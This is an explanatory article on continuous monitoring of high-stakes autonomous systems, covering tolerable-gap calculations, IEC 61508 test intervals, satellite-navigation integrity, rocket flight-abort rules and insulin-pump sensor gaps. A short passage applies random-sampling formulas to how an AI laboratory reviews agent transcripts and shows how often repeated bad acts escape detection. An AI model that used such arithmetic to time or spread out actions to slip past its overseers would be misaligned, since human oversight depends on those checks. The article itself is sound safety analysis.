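# Uninterrupted monitoring as a safety requirement for high-stakes autonomous systems

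## What uninterrupted monitoring means and how a tolerable gap is calculated

Uninterrupted monitoring is a safety requirement that people or machines observe a dangerous system for as long as it runs, so that someone or something can intervene before the system does harm. Regulators, standards bodies and companies apply it to systems that act without a person approving each step. They word the requirement in many different ways and seldom specify how much monitoring is enough.

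A patient under general anaesthetic cannot alert anyone if a breathing hose comes loose. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Standards for Basic Anesthetic Monitoring* (1986, last reaffirmed in 2020) therefore requires a qualified person to stay in the room throughout. The electrocardiogram, a trace of the heart's electrical activity, must be displayed continuously, but blood pressure need only be checked at least every five minutes. The patient still counts as monitored between those checks, even though no one is measuring blood pressure for most of the operation.

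### Three meanings of "continuous"

The society deals with this by distinguishing "continuous", which a footnote defines as "prolonged without any interruption at any time", from "continual", defined as "repeated regularly and frequently in steady rapid succession". The heart trace is continuous, but the evaluation of oxygenation, breathing, circulation and temperature is only continual, and the society concedes that brief interruptions of this evaluation may be unavoidable. Even the person in the room, whose presence is supposed to be continuous, may watch from a distance during radiation or hand over to someone else in an emergency.

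The distinction between continuous and continual monitoring is easy to lose. OpenAnesthesia's *ASA Standards for Basic Anesthetic Monitoring* (2025), a summary for clinicians, lists "continuous monitoring of oxygenation, ventilation, circulation, and body temperature" among the requirements. The society's own text requires continual monitoring of these four, and the team need measure temperature only when it intends, expects or suspects a significant change. The summary therefore presents a much stricter rule than the one the society wrote.

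Computer security uses a third, looser meaning. *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues, 2011) is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guideline on monitoring government computer systems. It uses "continuous" to mean that an agency assesses its security often enough to support decisions about risk. The statute it cites requires assessments as often as the risk warrants, and at least once a year. The guideline also notes that data is collected at discrete intervals, no matter how frequently.

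That remark also applies outside government computing. Digital instruments take separate readings and people blink, so a designer can approach the first meaning but never fully achieve it. Some interval always remains, and somebody has to justify its length. A five-minute interval between blood pressure readings, for example, reflects either habit or a judgement about how fast a patient can deteriorate.

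### Where a gap can lie

Coverage is the share of a system's operation that the monitoring observes, counting units, activities and relevant signals as well as hours. A coverage gap is any part of the operation in which a hazard could develop without anyone or anything observing it and acting in time. Gaps can occur in five places, and the anaesthesia standard touches on all of them.

- Time: the monitor is off, or between two readings, as with the blood pressure cuff.
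- Units or activities left out: the standard does not apply to patients in labour or to pain management. A monitor can run for years without a break and never be pointed at the machine that fails.
- Signals not measured: a breathing tube in the wrong place may not show at once in the patient's colour or pulse, so the team must confirm its position by checking for carbon dioxide in the exhaled gas.
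- Problems seen but not recognised: the signal is there on the screen and neither the software nor the person flags it. The detection rate is the share of real problems within the observed activity that the monitor does flag. The society warns that correct use of its methods may still miss something.
- Alerts nobody acts on: the anaesthetist must be able to hear the low-oxygen alarm, since an alarm in an empty corridor protects no one. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that run on learned models, adds that human intervention offers little protection when operators lack the information, time or authority to use it.

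These losses compound. Suppose a monitor runs 99% of the time, covers 95% of the units, measures the relevant signal for 90% of hazards and flags 80% of the hazards it measures. Suppose also that staff act in time on 90% of the flags. If these five rates are independent, staff act in time on only about 61% of hazards, even though the operator could truthfully advertise 99% uptime.

### The tolerable gap

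How long may an interruption last? Time to harm is the shortest time from the start of a fault to damage that nobody can any longer prevent. The worst case is a fault that begins at the very moment monitoring stops. The whole interruption then passes with nobody aware of anything. After it ends, the monitor still has to detect the fault, a person or program has to decide what to do, and the remedy has to take effect. All of that must fit:

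interruption + detection + decision + action ≤ time to harm

The tolerable gap is the longest interruption that satisfies this, which is to say the time to harm minus the other three terms.

Suppose a chemical reactor's cooling pump fails, and the pressure reaches the vessel's limit 600 seconds later. The gauge takes 20 seconds to show a clear rise, the operator takes 180 seconds to understand it and decide what to do, and a relief valve takes 40 seconds to open. These steps total 240 seconds, leaving a tolerable gap of 360 seconds between readings. A reading every five minutes leaves a minute to spare, but a reading every ten minutes could come too late.

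If the plant runs hotter and the time to harm falls to 200 seconds, the tolerable gap becomes minus 40 seconds. Even an operator who never looks away from the gauge would respond too late, so a rule requiring uninterrupted watching would not prevent the harm, even if followed perfectly. If an automatic trip replaces the operator and decides in one second, the response takes 61 seconds and the tolerable gap rises to 139 seconds.

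Engineers have worked with a version of this inequality for decades. In IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, the time available is called the process safety time. *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems* (Brown, 2000), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the original definition: the period between a failure in the equipment or its control system and the hazardous event, if the safety function does not act. *The Importance of Time*, from the chipmaker Analog Devices, quotes a later wording, in which the period ends at the time by which the protective action has to be complete. The later wording is safer to calculate with because it allows for the time the action takes, such as the time a valve needs to close before a vessel bursts.

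In the standard, the diagnostic test interval corresponds to the interruption in monitoring. An electronic safety system tests itself at intervals, and if it breaks just after one test, the fault goes unnoticed until the next, leaving the plant unprotected. A single-channel system has no spare, so its test interval plus the time needed to reach a safe state must be shorter than the process safety time. This assumes the worst case, in which the safety system and the plant fail at the same time.

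There are two exceptions to the requirement. The first is a system with two channels, where, as Analog Devices notes, the second channel can still bring the system to a safe state while the first is broken, so the test interval matters less. The second is a system tested at least a hundred times as often as dangerous conditions arise. exida's *The Meaning of Diagnostic Test Interval and Its Impact on the Performance* gives the example of a plant with one dangerous condition a week, where a test interval under 1.68 hours, a hundredth of a week, has no significant effect on safety. But 1.68 hours may be far longer than the process safety time, so harm could well develop within the gap. The original requirement keeps the gap too short for that to happen, while the hundredfold rule relies on a hazard being unlikely to occur during the gap.

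The terms of the inequality can also change as equipment ages. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, discusses the common rule of thumb that an automatic protective function should respond in less than half the process safety time. He finds the rule somewhat arbitrary because it ignores how long the equipment will serve and what it handles. Valves foul and stick, and sensors slow down. He calculates that a 50% margin allows the response time to grow by 10% of its original value every year for ten years. If only the reactor's valve aged at that rate, it would take 80 seconds to open instead of 40, and the tolerable gap would shrink from 360 seconds to 320. The five-minute reading would still fit, with 20 seconds left.

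Dearden also measures time from the trip point, the reading at which the protective function activates, because it may be impossible to tell when the fault began. That is reasonable as long as both sides of the inequality use the same starting point. An engineer who counts the time to harm from the start of the fault but the response time from the trip point will overestimate the time available to respond, because some of it has passed before the trip point is reached.

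When a system cannot respond any faster, a designer can sometimes use distance to lengthen the time to harm. According to Analog Devices, engineers working to machine safety standards generally assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second. At that speed, a laser scanner that detects someone two metres from a robot arm gives 1.25 seconds of warning, and one that detects them at four metres gives 2.5 seconds. The full calculation also allows for the robot's own speed and braking.

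### What an availability figure leaves out

Suppliers usually describe a monitor's reliability by its availability, the fraction of time it works. A year has 8,760 hours, so a monitor with 99.9% availability is down for 8.76 hours a year. In a fleet of a thousand machines, each with its own such monitor, one machine on average is unwatched at any moment.

The percentage also doesn't show how the downtime is distributed. The same 8.76 hours could be 31,536 well-spaced dropouts of one second each, or one continuous outage. The short dropouts would be harmless for the reactor with a tolerable gap of 360 seconds, but the continuous outage would not. An availability target therefore doesn't limit the length of a gap, though it is often the only number in a contract.

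How long a monitor stays down depends heavily on whether anyone notices the failure. Inside GNSS, a trade magazine on satellite navigation, approximates the probability of finding a system in a failed state as the failure rate times the mean duration of a failure. Suppose a monitor fails once in ten years. If the failure triggers an alert and a technician repairs the monitor within a day, it is down 0.027% of the time. If the same monitor fails silently, so that the failure looks like an uneventful period, and the owner tests it once a year, the failure lasts half a year on average. The monitor is then down 5% of the time, about 180 times as much.

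The yearly test can also miss the fault. HSE has observed that periodic tests sometimes fail to reveal some failure modes. The canisters of an explosion suppression system are an extreme case because testing one destroys it.

The usual remedy for an unreliable monitor is to add a second one. Two monitors with 99% availability are each down 1% of the time, and if their failures are independent, both are down together 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. But monitors often share dependencies. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists software, communication, calibration and power as ones that redundant parts may share. A common-cause failure is a single event that disables several monitors at once, or that disables the monitor and also creates the hazard.

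Suppose a tenth of each monitor's downtime comes from such shared events. Shared events then disable both monitors 0.1% of the time, and their remaining downtime, 0.9% each, overlaps by chance 0.0081% of the time. The total is about 0.11%, or nine and a half hours a year, which is eleven times the figure under independence. Because almost all of this comes from shared events, a third monitor of the same kind would reduce the total only from 0.108% to 0.100%. Spending the money on a separate power supply would reduce it more.

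### Hazards that do not arrive at random

Safety depends on the probability that the monitor is down when a hazard begins, which can't be determined from availability alone. A monitor that is down 1% of the time will leave more than 1% of hazards unwatched if hazards are more likely to begin while it is down than while it is up.

Suppose a monitor is available 99% of the time, and hazards arise ten times as often per hour during its downtime as at other times. In every 100 hours, the one hour of downtime has a weight of 10, and the 99 hours of normal running have a weight of 1 each. The monitor therefore misses 10/109 of the hazards, or about 9%, compared with the 1% that the shortcut predicts.

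An electrical fault that stops both a cooling pump and its alarm produces this pattern. In the extreme case, an opponent can see when the monitor is off and waits for that moment, so nearly every hazard falls in the 1%. Dependence can also reduce the number of unwatched hazards. A factory that services its monitors only while the machines are idle may have several percent monitor downtime and no unwatched hazards. The hundredfold rule in IEC 61508 depends on the same assumption of independence, as does any argument that a gap is acceptable because it is rare.

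### Looking at a sample

Many monitors examine a random share of what happens instead of everything. A customs officer opens one crate in ten; an AI laboratory may read a fraction of its agents' transcripts. If each act has a probability p of review, it escapes with probability 1 − p, and k acts all escape with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that a reviewer looks at one or more of them is therefore

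1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 10% sample, a single act has a 10% chance of review. Ten acts have a 65% chance that a reviewer sees at least one, and 44 acts have a 99% chance. With a 1% sample, it takes 69 acts to reach a 50% chance. Reviewers may not recognise a bad act when they see it, so the sampling rate should be multiplied by the detection rate. If a reviewer recognises half of the bad acts they see, the chance of catching someone who commits ten under a 10% sample falls from 65% to 40%.

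Sampling therefore works best against repeated bad acts. It is weak against a single act that does irreversible damage, or when the reviewer reaches the sample after the time to harm has run out. The formula also assumes that each act is sampled independently. If the reviewer samples whole days or whole machines, and all the bad acts happened on a single day or machine, k is effectively 1.

### Heartbeats and fallback states

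Silent failures call for a heartbeat, a regular signal whose absence shows that a monitor or link has failed. An electronic version is the watchdog timer, a countdown that a working processor keeps resetting. When the processor hangs, the countdown reaches zero and the timer puts the system into a safe state. Analog Devices recommends a timer that also reacts to resets that come too early, because a processor stuck in a tight loop may send resets rapidly without doing its work.

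A heartbeat has to have a deadline. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, explain why in terms of logic. If the requirement is only that an aircraft will eventually receive a landing command, no observation can ever show a violation, because the command may still come. "Each second, the lidar sensor shall produce a value" is a rule that a program can check. (Lidar measures distance with laser light.)

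A longer deadline reduces false shutdowns but delays the response to a real failure. Suppose the reactor's monitor sends a beat every 10 seconds, and one beat in a thousand is lost in transmission even though the monitor is working. At 8,640 beats a day, a plant that shuts down at the first missing beat will do so falsely eight or nine times daily. If it waits for three missing beats in a row, and the losses are independent, a false shutdown happens about once in three centuries. The plant then takes 30 seconds to detect a real failure, a delay the reactor can easily tolerate. In practice, losses tend to come in bursts, so false shutdowns would be more frequent than this estimate.

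A heartbeat signal proves only that the component sending it is running. A program can keep sending one every second while the sensor it reads is stuck at yesterday's value. A better test sends an artificial fault through the whole chain, from sensor to alarm, and checks that the alarm sounds.

The fallback state is what the system does by itself when the beat stops and monitoring is lost. It may stop, hold its position or revert to a simpler mode. If the fallback is automatic, the decision term in the inequality is close to zero. At the reactor, 30 seconds of missing beats plus 40 seconds for the valve makes 70 seconds, and no operator has to act.

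Schirmer and colleagues describe a general design from the standards body ASTM International for aircraft whose software is too complex to verify. A safety monitor watches the complex function and, when it detects a violation, switches control to a simpler recovery function for which engineers have strong evidence. The system can make the same switch when the monitor stops sending signals, provided the recovery function does not depend on whatever has failed.

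The safe state for a spinning motor is to stop, but stopping a robot that is balancing or holding a load may hurt someone. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* concludes that no response is safe for every machine. A rocket cannot pause in mid-air, and launch rules limit how long it may fly without tracking data. For industrial plants, Lundteigen (2026) describes a middle course between stopping and carrying on in *Functional Safety*. While a safety function is out of service, other measures must take its place, and someone must monitor those measures too.

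### Aircraft approaches: when stopping is the danger

Satellite navigation is a real example of the trade-off. An aircraft can descend towards a runway in cloud using satellite signals alone. If a satellite sends bad data, the instruments may show the crew a wrong position that looks normal. Aviation authorities therefore have the signals monitored. In the United States, a network of ground stations in the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) checks the GPS signals and sends corrections and warnings to aircraft through other satellites.

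Integrity is the degree to which a crew can trust the position they see. The receiver calculates a bound on its own error. According to *Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel* (Walter, Enge and DeCleene, 2012), the integrity requirement is that the true error exceeds this bound in fewer than 1 in 10 million approaches. The paper stresses that this applies to each individual approach. A good yearly average would not be enough, since it could conceal a few afternoons when the system was dangerous for everyone.

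In satellite navigation, the tolerable gap is called the time to alert. Inside GNSS defines it as the longest a fault can last without a warning before it counts as a possible loss of integrity. The limit is shorter where harm could come sooner. A table from ESA, the European Space Agency, allows five minutes for one class of en route flight, where the aircraft may be up to four nautical miles off before an alert is due, and 15 seconds where the distance limit is one or two miles. The *ARAIM Milestone 2 Report*, by ARAIM TSG, a joint American and European working group, requires a warning within six seconds for approaches with vertical guidance down to about 200 feet. An older specification from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, set 6.2 seconds for WAAS on precision approaches.

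Warning the crew at the slightest doubt has drawbacks. After a warning close to the ground, the crew may have to abandon the approach and climb away in cloud, with less fuel and more work. *Continuity and Availability Evaluation in Horizontal ARAIM* (2021), a study of satellite monitoring in cruising flight, makes the general point that a designer could improve integrity by issuing frequent alerts, but the interruptions would make the system "impractical or even unsafe". Aviation therefore also sets a continuity requirement, which limits the probability that the service breaks off unexpectedly once an operation is under way.

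Availability is the third requirement, and it can be far looser, because a crew who learn of an outage before they begin a descent can wait, or choose another kind of approach or another airport. An outage during the descent would force an emergency manoeuvre. The FAA specification required precision approach service at least 95% of the time at any point in the area served, which permits 438 hours without it in a year. The FAA's continuity requirement for the fault-detection function outside precision approaches even excluded outages of under five minutes.

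A rough calculation shows when continuing through a gap in monitoring is safer than stopping. Suppose, with invented figures, that dangerous satellite faults begin once in 10,000 hours and that breaking off an approach has a one-in-a-million risk of causing an accident. During a ten-second loss of monitoring, the chance that a fault begins is about 0.28 in a million, so continuing would be safer even if every such fault were fatal. On that assumption, the two risks are equal at 36 seconds, and the crew should break off the approach if the gap lasts longer. If faults were ten times as frequent, the break-even point would be 3.6 seconds.

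This gives a second limit on the gap, separate from the time to harm, but it again assumes that faults and losses of monitoring are independent. If one disturbance in the upper atmosphere can both corrupt the position and cut off the warnings, then the loss of monitoring is itself evidence of a fault, and the 36-second figure no longer applies. The published requirements are also limited in scope. In the regulations of the Philippine aviation authority, CAAP (2023), the requirements for satellite signals assume a receiver with no failures that affect integrity, continuity or availability. That is a sensible way to specify a signal, but it means the requirements do not cover monitoring of the receiver itself.

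## Rocket launches: how long a vehicle may fly without tracking data

An aircraft crew that loses satellite guidance during an approach can climb away and try again, but a rocket under power can't pause its flight. If it turns the wrong way soon after lift-off, its engines can carry it towards a town. Range safety is the practice of ending the flight before that happens, usually by blowing the rocket apart or shutting off its engines. Debris still falls, so the aim is for it to land where there are few people or none.

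Somebody therefore has to know where the rocket is. The FAA's *Flight Abort Hazard Control Strategy* (2024), a set of workshop slides from the US regulator, describes the traditional arrangement. The vehicle transmits its GPS position to the ground, and radar tracks it separately. A safety officer watches a map of the instantaneous impact point, which is where the vehicle would come down if its thrust stopped at that moment. If this point crosses any of the lines marked on the map as flight safety limits, the officer sends a radio command that sets off charges on board to destroy the rocket.

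American rules require an abort system only where a failure could do serious harm. Harm is measured by the number of casualties expected if the failure happens, however unlikely the failure is. If that number exceeds 0.001 for any reasonably foreseeable failure, the operator must be able to abort the flight, unless the vehicle has proved about as reliable as a private aircraft. If it exceeds 0.01, the abort system must have a design reliability of 99.9%, demonstrated with 95% confidence. The FAA chose 0.01 partly because it is the average number of deaths on the ground when a private aircraft crashes.

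### The rule on lost data

When tracking fails, the officer can no longer tell whether the rocket has crossed a line. The older American rule addressed this with the data loss flight time. *Data loss flight time and planned safe flight state analyses* (2006), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines it as the shortest thrusting time in which a vehicle can go from normal flight to a state where its hazardous debris could reach a protected area. Before each launch, the operator had to calculate this time for successive moments of the flight. If tracking was lost for that long, the safety crew ended the flight.

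This is the worst-case time to harm, recalculated as the rocket moves.

The current rule, in part 450 of the same code, took effect in March 2021. It consolidates several sections of prescriptive requirements into one section with performance requirements (Larson, Ricketson and Wilde, 2021, *Workshop on Advisory Circular (AC) §450.108-1 Flight Abort Rule Development*). The old and new rules were both in force for five years. All licensing now falls under part 450 (FAA, 2026).

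The new text contains no formula for the permitted gap in tracking data. An operator must allow for the possible loss of valid data when it sets its flight safety limits, and must ensure that the safety system has the data it needs under all reasonably foreseeable conditions, including malfunctions. If the tracking data becomes invalid and the vehicle could still cross a limit, the system must abort the flight by whatever method the operator has justified.

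*Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), an FAA advisory circular that operators may choose not to follow, describes one accepted method. A countdown timer starts when all tracking data is lost. If it reaches zero before valid data returns, the system aborts the flight. The circular calls the length of the countdown the duration of acceptable data loss.

### How an operator calculates the countdown

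The operator first uses a computer model to simulate malfunctions at many points along the normal flight path. Each simulation follows the rocket until it reaches a boundary. The boundary can be a flight safety limit, the edge of the region in which the mission could still achieve something, or the point at which debris could reach a populated area outside the operator's control.

Some simulated rockets break up under the strain of the turn before they reach the boundary. The operator discards these cases because a rocket that has already broken up doesn't need to be destroyed. The operator then groups the remaining cases by when the failure began and takes the shortest time to the boundary in each group, usually rounding down to whole seconds.

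Suppose a rocket is flying parallel to a coast (the figures here are invented). Sixty seconds after lift-off, its impact point is 24 km offshore. The sharpest turn the rocket could survive would move that point towards the coast at 1 km a second, and debris would scatter up to 3 km around it.

The safety system takes time to act. The FAA's slides list five seconds as a typical assumption for the officer's reaction, and the equipment might take another second. The impact point would move 6 km in those six seconds. The operator also has to allow 3 km for the scatter, so the limit must be at least 9 km offshore. That leaves 15 km between the normal path and the limit, which the impact point would cover in 15 seconds.

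If tracking disappears at 60 seconds, the countdown reaches zero at 75 seconds. In the worst case, the impact point is just crossing the limit at that moment. Thrust ends at 81 seconds, when the impact point is 3 km offshore, and the outermost debris lands at the water's edge. A real operator would want more margin.

In this example, the position of the limit already allows for the reaction time in the inequality for a tolerable gap, so the operator does not subtract it from the 15 seconds. An operator who measured the time to the coast itself would have to subtract the reaction time, because the flight must end before debris could reach the shore.

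The countdown changes during the flight because the distance to the nearest limit and the speed of the impact point both change. The table continues the invented example. The gate in the fourth column is the point on the route where the duty to abort ends, 425 seconds into a normal flight.

| Time since lift-off | Normal path to nearest limit | Fastest approach to that limit | Normal time left to the gate | Countdown |
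|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 3 km | 0.3 km/s | 405 s | 10 s |
| 60 s | 15 km | 1 km/s | 365 s | 15 s |
| 200 s | 260 km | 4 km/s | 225 s | 65 s |
| 400 s | 300 km | 10 km/s | 25 s | none |

Near the launch pad, the rocket is slow, but people are close. Over open sea, it has far more room. Later, the impact point moves so fast that it covers 300 km in 30 seconds. The operator needs no countdown at that stage, however, because the rocket should pass the gate in 25 seconds.

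An operator may also choose a shorter countdown than the calculation allows. For example, the slides suggest capping the countdown on the assumption that lost tracking is unlikely to recover after a certain time. Another option is to abort soon after tracking is lost, even if time remains on the countdown. The wreckage then falls within a smaller area, which helps the emergency services.

### When destroying the rocket is the greater danger

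Most causes of data loss are harmless. A sensor may drop out for a few seconds, or an antenna may lose the signal as expected. But data loss can also mean that the rocket has turned off course, or that it has partly broken up and one motor is still flying. The FAA acknowledges in its circular that nobody can tell the harmless cases from the dangerous ones in real time. Destroying a healthy rocket creates a new hazard, even over open ocean, where there are ships and aircraft.

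For this reason the countdown has a minimum as well as a maximum. It should be long enough to give 99% confidence that data will return before it ends in an ordinary dropout. If GPS normally returns within eight seconds, every countdown in the table is long enough, but if it can take 12 seconds, the 10-second countdown near the pad is too short. The operator then has to refine the calculation, move the limits or change the mission.

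The length of the countdown also depends on what the rocket was doing when the data stopped. The long countdowns are for a rocket last seen in normal flight. One that had strayed but could still complete a useful mission is closer to the limits, so the simplest approach the circular accepts is to allow only the time the system needs to reacquire the signal, normally a second or less. If the rocket could no longer complete a useful mission, the flight should end at once, unless debris would then fall on a populated area.

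If the planned route crosses a populated area, a loss of tracking there calls for the opposite of the usual response, because destroying a rocket that may be flying normally would drop debris on the people below. The circular therefore recommends waiting until the rocket should have left the area, plus a few seconds. If data is still missing by then, aborting reduces the average risk, though nobody can be sure that it does so in a particular case. The same system must therefore be able to abort over open water and continue over a city, since each may be the safest fallback in its setting.

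### When the duty ends

Under the old rule, operators could stop calculating data loss flight times once a normal vehicle would reach the gate sooner than a failing one could endanger anyone. They could also stop at orbit, or at the point where the absence of a safety system would no longer add significantly to the risk. Similarly, the current rule allows an operator to stop using flight abort after checking that the rocket is healthy, if aborting would no longer materially reduce the risk of a serious accident and no especially failure-prone event, such as an engine ignition, remains. Under the circular, a reduction in expected casualties by a factor of less than two is not material.

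In the slides' example, a rocket launched from Central America heads across the Atlantic. Its second stage has nearly finished burning when the impact point approaches Africa. After the rocket passes a last performance check offshore, the operator ends the flight safety limits just before the impact point crosses the coast. The safety system is typically off from then on.

Operators may switch off the abort system with a continent still ahead because destroying the rocket so late in the burn might only exchange one pattern of falling debris for another. An accidental abort could also leave debris in orbit, which is one reason operators often want the system off. The rule thus permits a complete gap in protection once intervention is no longer useful, even though people are still at risk. Its justification depends on the last health check being right, because the abort system cannot correct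 anything after that.

### Moving the monitor on board

An autonomous flight safety system does the officer's job on board the rocket. A computer reads the vehicle's position and speed, compares them with limits loaded before launch, and issues the destruct command if the rocket violates them. Because neither the monitoring nor the command depends on a radio link to the ground, the safety system keeps working when the rocket flies beyond a tracking station's horizon.

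It also removes the slowest step in the response. According to the FAA circular, human delay is usually the largest part of the total, while hardware delays are typically under a second. In the coastal example, replacing the officer's five seconds with an almost immediate decision lets the operator draw the limit 4 km offshore instead of 9 km. The impact point then takes 20 seconds to reach the limit, so the rocket can fly without data for 20 seconds instead of 15.

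The computer still needs valid data, and its GPS receiver can lose the signal just as a ground station can, so it needs a countdown too. According to the circular, some current autonomous systems cannot determine whether the vehicle was in its normal flight path when the data vanished. Their countdown has to allow for the possibility that the rocket was already at a limit, so it is set to the shortest time from any limit to a populated area. The operator may have to move the limits further from people to make the countdown long enough to be workable.

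A person can also respond to a situation that no rule covers. Officers have traditionally been free to destroy a rocket that is "obviously erratic", a judgement that an autonomous system cannot make, according to the circular. The circular still describes numerical rules as preferable for any failure engineers can foresee, because officers' judgements vary.

An on-board monitor also depends on the accuracy of the data file loaded into it. The FAA slides call for evidence that the limits loaded into an autonomous system make it behave as the safety analysis predicted. If the same wrong number were loaded into both the guidance computer and the safety computer, the monitor could allow a flight in the wrong direction.

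### Ariane 5 flight VA241: a wrong heading and lost contact

A wrong number in the guidance data sent a European Ariane 5 rocket off course on 25 January 2018. The rocket took off from Kourou in French Guiana with two communications satellites. After an independent inquiry, the launch company Arianespace (2018) reported that the inertial units, which measure the rocket's orientation, required an azimuth, or compass angle, of 70 degrees for this mission, but the specification contained the usual 90. The rocket therefore flew 20 degrees too far south from the first seconds.

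The flight program otherwise worked correctly, so the rocket accurately followed the wrong course. A safety monitor that took its heading from the same inertial units would probably not have detected the error. An independent position source could have revealed it. Seradata's *Arianespace knows cause of Ariane 5 flight deviation* (2018) reports that the ground display did show the track veering south of its planned line.

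Controllers lost contact with the rocket 9 minutes and 26 seconds after lift-off. Arianespace attributed the loss to the rocket's deviation from its planned path. Seradata, which maintains a launch database, adds that the stations at Natal in Brazil and on Ascension Island were pointing to where the rocket should have been. At 1,000 km from the launch site, a 20-degree error puts a vehicle about 350 km from its planned position. The news report *Ariane 5 satellites in orbit but not in right location* (2018) describes how controllers waited nearly 30 minutes without contact, until the satellites' signals showed that they had reached orbit.

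This was a common-cause failure, because tracking was most likely to fail on the kind of flight that needed it. The FAA's countdown did not apply to this launch from French territory, but it accounts for such failures because it is based on the assumption that a loss of data may mean a malfunction. However, the length of the countdown depends on the vehicle's last known state. A controller who treated VA241 as a normal flight when the data was lost would have started a long countdown, although the rocket had been off course for nine minutes.

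There is a separate dispute over whether anyone should have destroyed the rocket. In an exchange published by the Assemblée nationale, a member of the French parliament claimed that it had flown over Kourou and put residents at risk, and the government replied that it had not flown over the town. Seradata reported that the rocket passed close by and that nobody tried to destroy it.

The FAA's circular uses this flight as an example of a rocket that is working properly but flying on the wrong heading. Such a rocket is no more likely to fail than one on the correct heading, so the American approach allows it to continue if the risk along its actual route is acceptable. That could justify the decision not to destroy VA241, but only if someone knew the risk along the new route, and the FAA gives no calculation of it.

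After the inquiry, Arianespace said that it would improve how it prepares and checks mission documents and add consistency checks. ESA's *Action plan approved for next Ariane 5 launches* (2018) explains that engineers test each mission on a simulator before launch, but that these tests do not cover a few parameters because of their nature. The plan called for better end-to-end checks of those parameters. Neither announcement mentions a change to the tracking stations, so the published remedies address the azimuth error but not what would happen if another rocket flew away from its tracking antennas.

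### Starship's first flight test: a late break-up

On 20 April 2023, SpaceX launched its Starship rocket from the coast of Texas on its first full flight test. The autonomous system detected that the vehicle had left its expected trajectory and issued a destruct command. According to an FAA letter quoted by MyRGV, a Texas news site, Starship broke up "after an unexpected delay". Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, said the system took nearly a minute to explode the vehicle, much longer than expected (Fortune, 2023).

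The monitor had observed the problem and the computer had made its decision, but the action took far longer than planned, so more tracking data would not have helped. In the coastal example, the operator allowed one second for the equipment to act. If the engines instead kept pushing the impact point towards the shore at 1 km a second for a minute after the command, the impact point would travel 60 km, and no countdown based on the original 24 km would be safe.

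That calculation gives an upper bound on the problem, because Musk's figure includes all the time up to the explosion. For setting limits, the FAA counts the delay only until the impact point stops moving or the thrust ends, and a rocket can lose thrust before it breaks apart. Still, an operator that had relied on the rocket breaking up promptly would have been wrong about where and how the debris would fall.

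The delay also shows why a reliability target needs a time limit. Without one, an abort system that took a minute to destroy the rocket could still meet a 99.9% target if it worked 999 times out of 1,000 when triggered. The current rule partly covers this by requiring operators to include time delays, with their uncertainty, when they set flight safety limits, but this helps only if their tests have found the true delay.

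SpaceX led the investigation under FAA oversight. The FAA closed it in September 2023 and listed 63 corrective actions, including further analysis and testing of the autonomous flight safety system (FAA, 2023). SpaceX said it had improved the system's reliability, according to SpaceNews. The original licence covered only one launch, and the FAA's closing letter required SpaceX to show, when it applied to fly again, that it had carried out the corrective actions.

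## Automated insulin delivery: a rule against gaps in sensor data

A rocket has to be tracked for minutes, but the sensor that guides an automated insulin pump has to work day and night for up to two weeks. The wearer is asleep for about a third of that time.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they take it as a drug. Too much insulin can cause seizures, coma or death. Too little lets glucose build up and can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, which can also be fatal.

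An automated system repeatedly adjusts the insulin dose using a sensor that measures glucose in the fluid just beneath the skin and sends each reading to the pump by radio. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), one such program, Control-IQ+, uses the readings and a glucose forecast to raise, lower or suspend basal insulin, the steady background supply. It can also give an extra dose when glucose is high. It makes these adjustments without anyone approving each one. Tandem Diabetes Care, which makes the program and the pumps that run it, says the program adjusts insulin every five minutes.

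The time to harm depends on the glucose level and how fast it is changing. Suppose a sleeper's glucose is 110 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and falling by 2 mg/dL a minute. It will reach 55, a dangerously low level, in about 27 minutes. If waking and eating sugar take five minutes and the sugar needs another ten to work (both figures are invented), the tolerable gap is 12 minutes. With a reading every five minutes, the system can miss one reading but not two. If the same person were at 150 and falling by 1 mg/dL a minute, the tolerable gap would be 80 minutes.

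### What the American rule requires

The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets conditions for monitors that send their readings to other devices, including automated pumps. It put into regulations the agency's March 2018 decision about one product, the Dexcom G6. The maker must show that, throughout the sensor's claimed life, there are no "clinically significant gaps in sensor data availability" that would prevent a connected device from working as intended.

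The rule does not set a maximum gap length in minutes. Like the anaesthesia standard, it also does not require uninterrupted measurement, because it defines these monitors as measuring glucose "continuously or frequently". A gap breaks the rule if the pump can no longer serve its purpose.

That test is sensible because the tolerable gap varies so widely, but it is hard to apply. The rule refers to "any" connected device, so a sensor maker has to consider other companies' pumps, each with its own way of handling missing data. The rule also requires readings to reach those devices in real time and at clinically meaningful intervals. The labelling must describe how often gaps occurred in the clinical study and how long they lasted, which is information a pump designer can use.

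Most of the rule's numbers concern accuracy. When the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL, for example, the maker must show with 95% confidence that more than 85% of readings are within 15 mg/dL of a laboratory measurement. No reading may be below 70 mg/dL when the true value is above 180. When glucose is falling by more than 2 mg/dL a minute, at most 1% of readings may show it rising by more than 1 mg/dL a minute.

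### How a maker shows that the gaps are small

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the Dexcom G7 15 Day, a sensor for adults, gives an example of the evidence. The sensor reports every five minutes, or 288 times a day. In a study with 130 participants, the capture rate, or share of readings that got through, was 99.2% on the first day, stayed above 99% until day 10, and fell to 96.9% on day 15.

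On day 15, the average sensor lost about nine readings, or 45 minutes of data. Isolated losses would do little harm, because the pump would still receive a reading at least every ten minutes. But losing all nine in a row would leave 50 minutes between readings, long enough for glucose falling at 2 mg/dL a minute to drop from 150 to 50. Some sensors could also have lost far more than the average. If five of the 75 sensors still providing data that day accounted for all the losses, each would have lost about 11 hours of data.

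The summary gives no lengths for the dropouts, so it doesn't show which of these patterns occurred.

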